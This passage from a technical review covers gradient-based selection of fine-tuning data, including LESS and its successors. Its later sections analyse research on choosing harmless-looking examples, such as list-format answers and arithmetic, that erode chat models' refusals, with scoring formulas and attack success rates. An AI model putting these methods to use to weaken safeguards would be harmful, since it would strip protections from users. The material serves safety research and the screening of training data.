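| Chosen by gradient dot product | 7 points | 22 points |
| Chosen by BM25 | 15 points | – |
| All those annotated as stating the facts | 9 points | – |

BM25 selected 76 per cent of the annotated examples and EK-FAC with log-odds selected only 27 per cent, yet removing EK-FAC's selection lowered the score about three times as much. Removing every annotated example lowered it by only 9 points. The model must therefore have been able to learn most of these answers from other training data, which is the redundancy problem again. Ranking methods by how many annotated documents they retrieve, as the Controlled Attribution Benchmark does, can give a different order from ranking them by retraining.

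With log-odds scores, the removals also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type as the 50, by 8 to 15 points. Yu and colleagues explain that this happened because some of the highest-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answers for a type of question, such as what sort of word should fill the gap.

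## Choosing data to teach a skill

Gradient similarity can be useful for selecting training data even if it predicts the effects of single examples badly, because the selected set only has to teach a skill better than a random set of the same size. The best-known method of this kind is LESS (Low-rank Gradient Similarity Search), by Xia and colleagues.

### How LESS works

LESS needs a large pool of instructions with answers and a few reference examples of the target skill. Xia and colleagues' pool had about 270,000 examples. Of these, 100,000 came from FLAN V2, a collection of standard language tasks written as instructions, and another 100,000 had answers with step-by-step reasoning. The rest came from Dolly and Open Assistant, two datasets of open-ended requests and answers written by people. The reference sets had 285 questions for MMLU, 69 for BBH and nine for TyDiQA, one per language.

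The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the step that Adam would take on each candidate, and the ordinary loss gradient of each reference example.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers.
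4. Average the reference gradients within each subtask, such as one of MMLU's 57 subjects. Take the cosine between this average and each candidate's step, and add up the cosines over the four checkpoints.
5. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5 per cent of the pool.
6. Train the target model on the examples kept.

The score of candidate $z$ for subtask $j$ in step 4 is

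$$\text{score}(z,j)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\bar g_j(\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that epoch, $\bar g_j$ is the subtask's average reference gradient and $\Gamma$ is Adam's step.

Choosing data with TracIn-style scores is circular, because the scores require checkpoints from a run on the chosen data. With Adam, they also require the optimizer's running averages from that run. LESS avoids this problem by taking both the checkpoints and the running averages from the warmup in step 1, which trains on randomly chosen data. This assumes that gradients change in much the same way during the two runs.

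At Adam's usual settings, a new gradient gets only a tenth of the weight in the running average that sets the direction of the step. The rest comes from the warmup and is the same for every candidate, so the steps that LESS compares have a component in common.

Computing the candidates' features took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. The time and storage grow in proportion to the size of the pool and the number of checkpoints. Once the features exist, selecting data for a new skill takes less than a minute.

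### Gains over random selection

Xia and colleagues used LoRA to train three models on the selected 5 per cent, on a random 5 per cent and on the whole pool. The scores for the 5 per cent sets are averages over three runs.

| Model and test | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
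| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points (2.5 on average). In five of the nine it also beat training on the whole pool, probably because the pool contains data that is irrelevant or harmful to the target skill. On MMLU, however, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B did best with no instruction tuning, so selecting the data well only reduced the harm from fine-tuning.

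On Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues also tried three data selection methods that need less compute. BM25, which matches words, scored 47.6 on MMLU, 52.7 on TyDiQA and 39.8 on BBH, at most 1.1 points better than random selection. DSIR, which matches the frequencies of short word sequences, and RDS, which compares the model's internal representations, both did worse than random on all three tests. Training directly on the reference examples gave 47.3, 52.8 and 36.5, so the reference examples were more useful for selecting training data than for training the model directly.

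The examples LESS selects seem to match the target's type of task more than its topic or language. For one Bengali question about a passage, BM25 and RDS returned Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS returned an English question about a passage. This fits the later finding by Kim, Jung and colleagues that gradient similarity follows the form of the answer.

Gradients from one model can select training data for another. When Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B's gradients to select data for the two other models, the results were better than with each model's own gradients in three of six comparisons, equal in one and worse in two. If the similarity scores were accurate forecasts for a particular model, its own gradients should usually select better data. The scores probably reflect something about the data that holds across similar models. The method did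 not transfer between more distant models. Llama-2-7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 on TyDiQA when trained on data selected by Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, respectively, compared with 52.7 for randomly selected data.

These experiments show that LESS beats random selection on average, but they don't show how accurate its predictions are. Xia and colleagues never compared a predicted gain with the actual one, and a sum of cosines couldn't have predicted the size of a gain. LESS could also rank most of the pool badly and still produce the gains in the table, as long as the 5 per cent it ranked highest was more useful than average.

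### Warmup, Adam and normalisation

Xia and colleagues tested which parts of LESS matter by changing them one at a time and retraining Llama-2-7B. These are the average scores over the three tests:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.0 |
| Dot product instead of cosine | 45.7 |
| No warmup, gradients from the starting model | 46.2 |
| No warmup, gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.2 |
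| One warmup checkpoint instead of four | 47.8 |
| **Standard LESS** | **49.3** |
| Warmup on 25% of the pool | 49.9 |
| Warmup on the whole pool | 50.5 |
| Warmup on the whole pool, ordinary gradients instead of Adam's steps | 49.7 |
| Warmup on the whole pool, signs of the gradients only | 47.8 |

Without the warmup, LESS was hardly better than random selection, which weakens the case for forecasts made before any training. The versions without a warmup used ordinary gradients because Adam's running averages from pre-training were not available. But this explains little of the shortfall, since ordinary gradients lost only 0.8 points after a warmup on the whole pool. Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a lot in the first steps of instruction tuning, which matches later measurements by Nikdan and colleagues.

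Normalising the gradients matters as much as the warmup, because raw dot products favour short answers. Accounting for Adam's adjustment is less important. Kernel theory suggests approximating early training with Adam by using only the signs of the gradients, but this worked worse than using ordinary gradients. The number of dimensions the gradients were compressed to also made little difference. In single runs after a warmup on the whole pool, the average score rose from 48.4 with 1,024 dimensions to 49.7 with 8,192.

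### Larger pools and a stronger baseline

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared LESS with other methods on seven tests. For each test, they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained all of Llama-2-7B's weights on them instead of using LoRA. The strongest competitor was RDS+, an improved way of comparing internal representations. It averages the last layer's vectors for all the tokens in an example, giving later tokens more weight, whereas the version that Xia and colleagues had tested used only the last token.

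| Test | Random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.2 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 27.0 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 83.5 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 18.4 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

LESS beat random selection by 3.3 points on average, but by only 0.7 points over the six tests other than AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval scores are also sensitive to which datasets the examples come from. A random set that drew equally from each source scored 33.2. LESS did worse than all the other methods on programming. The gains that Xia and colleagues had found on MMLU and BBH almost disappeared, and only the gain on TyDiQA remained.

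The comparison isn't entirely even, because Ivison and colleagues tuned RDS+ themselves but used the published code for LESS. The scores for both methods come from single runs. RDS+ also takes much less compute, because it doesn't need gradients.

Ivison and colleagues then enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples, closer to the size that developers of released models use. The average score for RDS+ rose to 50.5, while random selection stayed at 40.7. They didn't have enough compute to run LESS on this pool, since it would have meant computing gradients three times for every example. That would take roughly 770 GPU-hours at the speed Xia and colleagues reported.

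They also selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests together. Only RDS+ and one text-embedding method did better than random selection balanced across sources. The result shows that many selection methods fail at scale, but it doesn't show that gradient similarity does, because the experiment didn't include LESS.

### Does the ranking hold across the whole pool?

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested the whole ranking, not only the top. They ordered a pool of about 198,000 examples by similarity to the reference examples, divided it into ten equal groups and trained Llama-2-7B on the 500 closest examples in each group. They did this for five target tasks and three similarity measures: LESS gradients, RDS+ and an off-the-shelf text encoder. If a ranking is accurate, the loss on the reference examples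 should rise steadily from the first group to the tenth.

It did with LESS on all five tasks, and the first group always had the lowest loss. The other two rankings had little relation to the loss, and in some cases the most distant group had the lowest loss. This is probably the best evidence that gradient similarity ranks data correctly by its effect on the loss. It is also a fair test of the forecast, because the forecast is about the loss on the same reference examples.

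The link to test performance was weaker. Test scores fell with distance on four of the five tasks. But in the closest group, examples chosen with the text encoder gave better test scores than those chosen with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the reference examples. GSM8K had only eight reference problems and TyDiQA only nine, so lowering the loss on them may not teach the model much about the rest of the task. Nayak and colleagues also divided the closest group into ten smaller ones. LESS still ranked these well by loss, but training on them gave similar test scores.

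They also found a fault in LESS's selection rule. It keeps the candidates with the highest score on any reference example or subtask, so a few examples or subtasks can determine the whole selection. Suppose the skill has two reference examples, one in algebra and one in history. The best three candidates for algebra have cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, and the best three for history have 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. If three candidates are needed, LESS's rule selects all three from algebra. A round-robin rule, which selects the best remaining candidate for each reference example in turn, selects two from algebra and one from history. With the same gradients, LESS's rule consistently did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Round-robin selection worked best for small training sets.

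Even with a better rule, the advantage over random selection shrank as the selected set grew from 500 examples to 10,000. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on that advantage whose leading term falls as $B^{-1/d}$ for $B$ examples and $d$-dimensional features. With $d=8{,}192$, going from 500 examples to 10,000 lowers this term by less than 0.04 per cent, so the bound can't explain the shrinking advantage unless the features vary in only a few dimensions, which they consider possible. A simpler explanation is that a larger selection has to include lower-ranked candidates.

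The results also depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to Dolci Instruct, LESS still predicted the loss well, but RDS+ and the text encoder matched or beat it on the tests. With some newer models, even the best selection methods did no better than the untuned model.

### When the highest scores make a bad training set

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, report a case where choosing the highest-scoring examples was much worse than choosing at random. Their pool contained 5,000 maths problems from GSM8K's training set and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, and the target was GSM8K. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, all of which were maths problems. The model scored 13 points lower on GSM8K than one trained on a random 1,000, about half of which came from Dolly. Su and colleagues attribute the gap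 to the narrow range of sources and lengths in the selected set.

They then added quotas, so that each source supplied half of the selected examples, spread evenly over four ranges of prompt length. With these quotas, the same kind of scores gave a result 12.2 points better than random selection. This gain must come mostly from the scores, which pick out useful examples within each group, because a random sample would have had nearly the same mix without quotas. The pool was half maths and half Dolly, and each length range held a quarter of the examples from its source.

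Su and colleagues also measured how quickly the scores go out of date. They kept the candidates' gradients from step 80 of the warmup and compared them with fresh reference gradients from step 120. This ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with one computed entirely at step 120, but its top 10 per cent missed 10 to 22 per cent of the examples that belonged there. Recomputing gradients for only the top 30 per cent of candidates recovered the correct selection in every case. Gradient features therefore stay useful for at least 40 steps once the early phase of training is over.

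### Gradients from the last layer

Most of the cost of LESS comes from passing gradients back through the whole model for every candidate. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, use only the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each possible token. For one token of the answer, this gradient is

$$g = (p - e_y)\,h^{\top},$$

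where $h$ is that last internal vector, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Running the model forwards gives all three, so no backward pass is necessary.

For two tokens, the dot product of these gradients splits into two factors:

$$g\cdot g' = \big[(p-e_y)\cdot(p'-e_{y'})\big]\,(h\cdot h').$$

The first factor compares the model's errors, and the second compares its internal vectors, much as RDS+ does. Two tokens therefore get a high score only if the model makes similar mistakes on them in similar contexts.

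Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models, five tasks and three sizes of training set. The average absolute difference in test score was 1.3 points between LESSER and LESS, 2.2 between LESSER and RDS+, and 2.6 between LESSER and random selection. In most comparisons, then, the choice of method made little difference to the score. These averages ignore which method did better, so LESSER didn't necessarily beat random selection by 2.6 points. Extracting features for 197,000 examples took an estimated 3.16 hours for LESSER and 56.16 for LESS.

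LESSER also did well in the test with ten groups. The correlation between distance and loss on the reference examples averaged 0.86 on Llama-2-7B and was positive for 19 of the 20 pairs of model and task. LESSER takes its gradients from the starting model, without a warmup, so its success seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that LESS fails without one. The two experiments differ in the layers they use, the selection rule, the pool and the way they train the final model, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

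LESSER and LESS selected almost entirely different data. Of the 5,000 examples that each chose for Llama-2-7B, an average of about 360 were the same, and about 130 would be expected by chance. To explain the similar results, Zhang and colleagues computed the total gradient of batches of 128 selected examples and subtracted the average gradient of a random batch. The median cosine between LESS and LESSER batches was 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two LESS batches, 0.03 between LESS and RDS+, and about zero between LESS and random selection. So different sets of examples can push the model in similar directions. LESS's results are therefore weaker evidence that its scores for individual examples are accurate.

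The effect of selection also came early. After ten of the 80 training steps, the models trained on LESS and LESSER selections had achieved 82 and 84 per cent of their largest fall in loss on the reference examples, compared with 35 per cent for random selection. This is what one would expect of a first-order forecast. It also fits the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), which lists fading benefits over longer training as a weakness of selection based on a single step.

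Selecting again during training may help with this. Zhang and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards for its own answers. They selected new problems every ten steps to teach a small maths model Countdown, a number puzzle that made up 11.8 per cent of the pool. With LESSER's selection, the model took 15 steps to match the final accuracy it reached with random selection, which was 70 per cent fewer steps. Using full gradients gave the same final accuracy as using only the last layer.

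### Text similarity and gradient similarity

Comparing texts with a text encoder takes less compute than comparing their gradients, but two sentences can mean nearly the same thing and still push a model's parameters in different directions. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 pairs of sentences from a benchmark of text similarity. The cosine between the sentences' embeddings (the vectors that a text encoder produces) correlated poorly with the cosine between their LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B.

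Sridharan and colleagues use gradient similarity to divide up a dataset instead of selecting from it. GradientSpace groups examples whose gradients point the same way and trains a separate LoRA correction for each group. A small text classifier, the router, then decides which correction to use for each new question. They compared this with grouping by text embeddings, and with ELREA, an earlier method that groups compressed gradients and combines several corrections for each answer. The mixed dataset contained 3,000 examples each from finance, story writing, programming and maths. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, in per cent:

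| Method | Mixed dataset | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA correction for all data | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Groups by text embedding | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| ELREA | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GradientSpace | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Grouping by gradient did better than grouping by text on all three datasets. The margin was 13.9 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 1.6 on GSM8K. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the text method always used five groups, while GradientSpace set the number of groups based on the data.

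Text was a poor guide to how similar the gradients in the sentence pairs were, but it can reveal which broad group an example's gradient belongs to. The router, which sees only the text of a question, picked the right gradient group 99.4 per cent of the time. Comparing the question's embedding with the average embedding of each group was right 95.1 per cent of the time.

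## Finding benign examples that erode refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models for one epoch on ordinary datasets: Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote, Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to talk about images. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, a benchmark now known as HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. These are the percentages of answers with the worst rating:

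| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 | – | – |

The starting figures vary because Qi and colleagues ran the safety test with each dataset's own system prompt. Training on 100 openly harmful examples did much more damage (80.0 per cent for Llama and 91.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but a strict enough content filter can catch such data. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker might instead search harmless data for the examples that do the most damage.

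### Scoring with two anchors

He and colleagues carried out that search, mainly to find out what makes harmless data dangerous. Their candidates came from Alpaca and Dolly, after a keyword filter had removed harmful entries and refusals. The method has five steps:

1. Take ten harmful requests, all about illegal activities, each with an answer that complies. Pair the same ten requests with refusals.
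2. At the starting model, compute the loss gradient of every anchor example and every candidate over the first ten tokens of the answer, and scale each gradient to length one.
3. Average the gradients of the harmful answers to get $g_{\text{harm}}$ and those of the refusals to get $g_{\text{safe}}$.
4. Score each candidate $z$, with scaled gradient $g(z)$, by
$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$
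5. Keep the 100 candidates with the highest scores.

Unlike LESS, the method has no warmup, so it is a forecast from the starting model alone. He and colleagues then fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights on the 100 examples for five epochs in batches of 20, which is only 25 steps. They tested the result on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the percentage that scored 5. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

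| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 (8.6) | 8.2 (5.0) |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.3 (17.4) |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6 (9.2) | 44.8 (8.2) |

The model's rate was zero before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8. So the chosen Alpaca examples did as much damage as harmful ones. On Dolly, the difference between the chosen examples and a random selection is far larger than the spread between runs, but the difference between the chosen examples and the whole dataset is not.

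The rates depend on how the answers are judged. Counting every answer without typical refusal phrases as a success gave 95.8 per cent for the chosen Alpaca examples, compared with 66.5 per cent when only answers with the worst rating counted. About 29 per cent of the answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but did not receive the worst rating.

The spreads for the chosen sets come from repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds, so they leave out the effect of choosing different anchors, which is large. Replacing the ten examples about illegal activities with ten hate-speech examples lowered the rate for the top 100 to 40.2 per cent. In a separate set of tests, halving the harmful anchor to five examples cut the rate from 54.8 to 17.1 per cent, close to the rate for random selection. He and colleagues suggest that anchors from one category give a cleaner average than a diverse set,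 but their tests don't show how to tell in advance which category to choose.

### Why one anchor gets the order wrong

The plain first-order forecast uses only the harmful anchor. It ranks candidates by $g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$, which predicts how much each one will lower the loss on harmful answers. If the forecast is a good guide to refusals, the top 100 should do the most damage and the bottom 100 the least. He and colleagues trained on both ends of the ranking, with one anchor and with two:

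| Ranking | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful anchor only | 46.6 (17.2) | 53.1 (10.5) | 4.9 (1.2) | 47.9 (16.1) |
| Both anchors | 66.5 (5.5) | 3.8 (1.3) | 53.3 (17.4) | 17.5 (12.0) |

With one anchor, ranking examples by gradient similarity was useless on Alpaca and backwards on Dolly. Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples most similar to the harmful ones weakened refusals no more than fine-tuning on a random set, while the least similar examples led the model to comply with harmful requests in almost half of the tests.

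He and colleagues suspect that something else about the examples, which similarity to the harmful anchor misses, also raises the attack success rate. One candidate is that refusing depends on how probable a refusal is relative to a harmful answer, and not on the harmful answer alone. Let $L_{\text{harm}}$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the average losses on the harmful answers and on the refusals. The gap $L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{harm}}$ grows as the model comes to favour complying. If we ignore the scaling of the gradients for a moment, a small training step on $z$ changes the gap by

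$$\eta\,\big(g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

which is the two-anchor score times the learning rate. The second anchor therefore keeps the linear forecast and gives it a better target.

Three invented candidates show how much this can matter:

| Candidate | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Two-anchor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of advice | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
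| A numbered list | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| A one-line sum | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

The paragraph is the most similar to harmful answers and the sum the least. But training on the paragraph raises the probability of refusals more than that of harmful answers. Training on the sum lowers both probabilities, and lowers that of refusals more, so the sum is the most dangerous of the three. Real candidates may well behave like this, because harmful answers and refusals reply to the same requests and their gradients therefore probably have a good deal in common. Subtracting one similarity from the other removes the common part.

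On this reading, the one-anchor failure is due more to the choice of target than to the Taylor expansion. Both rankings use gradients from the same starting weights, so if curvature had scrambled the effects of those 25 steps, adding a second set of starting gradients would have been very unlikely to fix the order. The damage also came early, when a linear forecast should be most accurate. In the separate tests, a single epoch of five steps on the top 100 examples produced an attack success rate of 48.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 after five epochs.

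Because of the scaling in step 2, the two-anchor score doesn't exactly forecast the gap. A model that reliably refuses has a very small gradient on its own refusals. If that gradient were forty times shorter than the harmful one, it would barely affect the raw score, and the two rankings would be almost the same. Scaling gives both anchors similar weight. It may also matter that many of the refusals open with nearly the same words, so their gradients point in similar directions instead of cancelling, as gradients from a wide range of answers would.

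He et al. also don't report the loss on the harmful answers after training. Training on the bottom 100 may have raised that loss, as the one-anchor forecast predicts, even though the model stopped refusing. Measuring the loss would show whether the forecast was wrong, or was right about the loss but not a guide to whether the model would refuse.

The lowest-ranked examples in the two-anchor ranking are safer than randomly selected ones on Alpaca (3.8 per cent against 13.0) but not on Dolly (17.5 against 8.2). The score is therefore better established for finding dangerous examples than safe ones. Low similarity to harmful answers alone does not guarantee safety either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even the 100 lowest-ranked examples broke refusals in a newer Llama model.

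Another possible reason both ends of the one-anchor ranking did damage on Alpaca is that the examples at each end resemble one another. The training steps from 100 similar examples add up, whereas those from 100 random ones partly cancel. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) supports this. It found that a random sample from a cluster of similar list-style questions did more damage than the 100 examples closest to a harmful anchor in the model's internal representations.

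### Lists and sums

Many of the chosen examples share an obvious format. With the illegal-activities anchor, 45 of the top 100 from Alpaca were requests for a list, and about half of the top Dolly examples had answers that began as lists. With the hate-speech anchor, 32 of the top 100 from Alpaca were sums or unit conversions.

He et al. tested whether the format itself weakens refusals. They picked 100 list requests and 100 mathematical questions from Alpaca at random, using keywords such as "Calculate" and "Convert". Then they took 100 random examples and rewrote only the answers, for instance by putting "1." at the start.

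| 100 examples from Alpaca | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 (8.6) |
| Random list requests | 39.4 (7.0) |
| Random examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 (5.4) |
| Random mathematical questions | 56.3 (10.0) |
| Chosen by gradient | 66.5 (5.5) |

The rewriting experiment is the most informative because the rate rose by more than 40 points even though the requests stayed the same. It also makes the gradients look less necessary. A keyword search for sums came within about ten points of the gradient method, which is roughly the spread between runs. The gradients helped discover which formats are dangerous, but someone who already knows those formats can do most of the damage, or most of the screening, without gradients.

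A likely reason is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has learned to begin every answer with "1." or a number is less likely to begin with "I cannot". In the samples that He and colleagues print, the fine-tuned models answered harmful requests with numbered lists. This fits the finding by Kim, Jung and colleagues that gradient similarity reflects the form of an answer more than its subject. Training examples on any topic can be dangerous if they teach a form that displaces the usual refusal.

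The average similarities match the forecast in sign. The average cosine with the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K (the school maths dataset) and −0.04 for random examples. These values are tiny and don't track the size of the damage, since random GSM8K examples gave an attack success rate of 41.0 per cent, about the same as random lists.

GSM8K is also a test of whether one can remove the danger and keep the benefit. He et al. trained on 100 of its problems at a time and measured accuracy on 500 others.

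| GSM8K examples | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 18.4 |
| Top 100 by two-anchor score | 53.4 (4.0) | 21.0 (2.0) |
| Random 100 | 41.0 (17.5) | 21.0 (1.4) |
| Bottom 100 | 19.4 (16.0) | 19.2 (1.7) |

They describe the accuracies as similar and conclude that the bottom 100 are still useful but much less harmful. However, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was also similar. Fine-tuning on the bottom 100 raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and fine-tuning on the random set raised it by 2.6. With spreads of one to two points, these results don't show whether the bottom 100 taught the model any mathematics.

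Smaller batches made the top GSM8K examples more harmful, and batches of 50 did much less damage than batches of 10 or 20. He et al. take this as a sign that small batches are closer to the single-example step in the derivation. But the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that smaller batches did more damage because they meant more training steps. Over five epochs at the same learning rate, batches of 10 give 50 steps and batches of 50 give only 10.

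### Other models and hidden states

He and colleagues also trained three other chat models on the Alpaca examples they had chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For comparison, they chose a second set by hidden-state matching, which takes the final hidden state of the last answer token as a summary of each example and looks for the candidates closest to the harmful ones. This needs only a forward pass through the model, so it is much cheaper than computing gradients. The attack success rates were:

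| Model trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by hidden state | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66.5 (5.5) | 71.0 (2.0) | 13.0 (8.6) |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 61.8 (4.0) | 71.8 (3.6) | 28.8 (8.5) |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 43.3 (11.3) | 57.0 (9.5) | 25.9 (3.4) |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 48.8 (7.5) | 49.3 (5.1) | 34.2 (8.0) |

The gradient-chosen examples damaged all four models more than random ones did, by 54 points on the model used to compute the gradients and by 33, 17 and 15 points on the others. The effect therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the model. Lists and sums presumably account for much of the part that transfers, since different models process them similarly.

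On Alpaca, hidden states did at least as well as gradients, and the examples they ranked highest were all lists. But on Dolly, the hidden-state selection reached 31.8 per cent, compared with 53.3 for gradients. On GSM8K, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, with 18.3 per cent for the top 100 and 47.3 for the bottom 100. He and colleagues conclude that gradients take more computation but are more stable across datasets.

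But they gave the gradient method two anchors and the hidden-state method only the harmful one. With the harmful anchor alone, gradients scored 46.6 on Alpaca and 4.9 on Dolly, below the hidden states' 71.0 and 31.8. The backwards order on GSM8K is the same kind of failure that one-anchor gradients showed on Dolly. The advantage they credit to gradients may therefore come from using refusals as a second anchor, and a fair comparison would have given the hidden-state method both anchors too. *DataShield* (2026) is consistent with this. It scores examples by how far they shift the hidden states along a direction associated with compliance, and reports that its selections did more damage than those of the other methods it tested.

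### Ranking examples by their own gradient

Anchors are a nuisance, since the results depend on which ones you pick. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, do without them. They compare each example's gradient with itself:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z) = \nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z) = \|\nabla\ell(z)\|^2.$$

To first order, one step on the example lowers its own loss by this number times the learning rate. Garima Pruthi and colleagues, who introduced TracIn, had used this number to find mislabelled training data, because a model has to change a lot to fit a wrong label. Guan and colleagues reason that an aligned model already fits ordinary safe answers well, so the harmless examples it fits worst might be the ones that push it out of its safe range.

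The 100 examples with the highest scores did damage Llama-2-7B-Chat, but over 90 per cent had extremely short answers, such as a person's first name or the word "cities". Xia and colleagues found the same bias towards short answers in raw dot products. Guan and colleagues confirmed that answer length matters by training on random examples grouped by answer length. Examples with answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful, but it then answered everything in a word or two, which limits its usefulness and the harm it can do.

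They corrected the score by adding a term for the answer's length in tokens:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log\big(\text{Self-Inf}(z)+1\big) + \log\big(\text{length}(z)+1\big).$$

Suppose a one-token answer has a self-influence of 100,000 and a 100-token answer has 5,000. The shorter answer's plain score is 20 times as high. With natural logarithms, the corrected scores are 12.2 and 13.1, so the longer answer ranks higher.

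Guan and colleagues used logarithms to put two quantities of very different size on a similar scale, but the formula also has a rough justification. If the gradients of an answer's $n$ tokens point in unrelated directions, the squared norm of their average falls as $1/n$. Adding the logarithm of $n$ amounts to multiplying by $n$, which cancels this effect. If the squared norm falls more slowly, as *In Good GRACEs* reports, the formula overcorrects and favours long answers. This may not be a drawback for an attacker. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, models fine-tuned on the corrected selection scored 3.85 for Alpaca and 3.48 for Dolly, compared with 1.60 and 1.58 for the uncorrected one.

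Guan and colleagues compared their score with the two-anchor ranking on HEx-PHI. They measured harmfulness as GPT-4's average rating over three runs, on a scale of 1 to 5, and utility as the MT-Bench score.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca: harmfulness | Alpaca: utility | Dolly: harmfulness | Dolly: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 3.61 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| 100 by two-anchor score | 3.52 | 4.06 | 3.40 | 4.01 |
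| 100 by corrected self-influence | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.48 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.18 for harmfulness and 5.40 for utility. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness to 3.55. The two selections made the model about equally harmful, and both were as damaging as the openly harmful examples.

This complicates the first-order explanation of He and colleagues' result, because self-influence contains no information about refusals. It measures only the length of a gradient, while the two-anchor score uses only the direction. If examples chosen without regard to refusals do as much damage as examples chosen to erode them, the damage alone is weak evidence that the forecast works. Both methods may also have reached the most damage the test can show, since neither does clearly more damage than harmful data, and in that case the test can't rank them. The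 contrast between the top and bottom examples under the two-anchor score is stronger evidence for that score.

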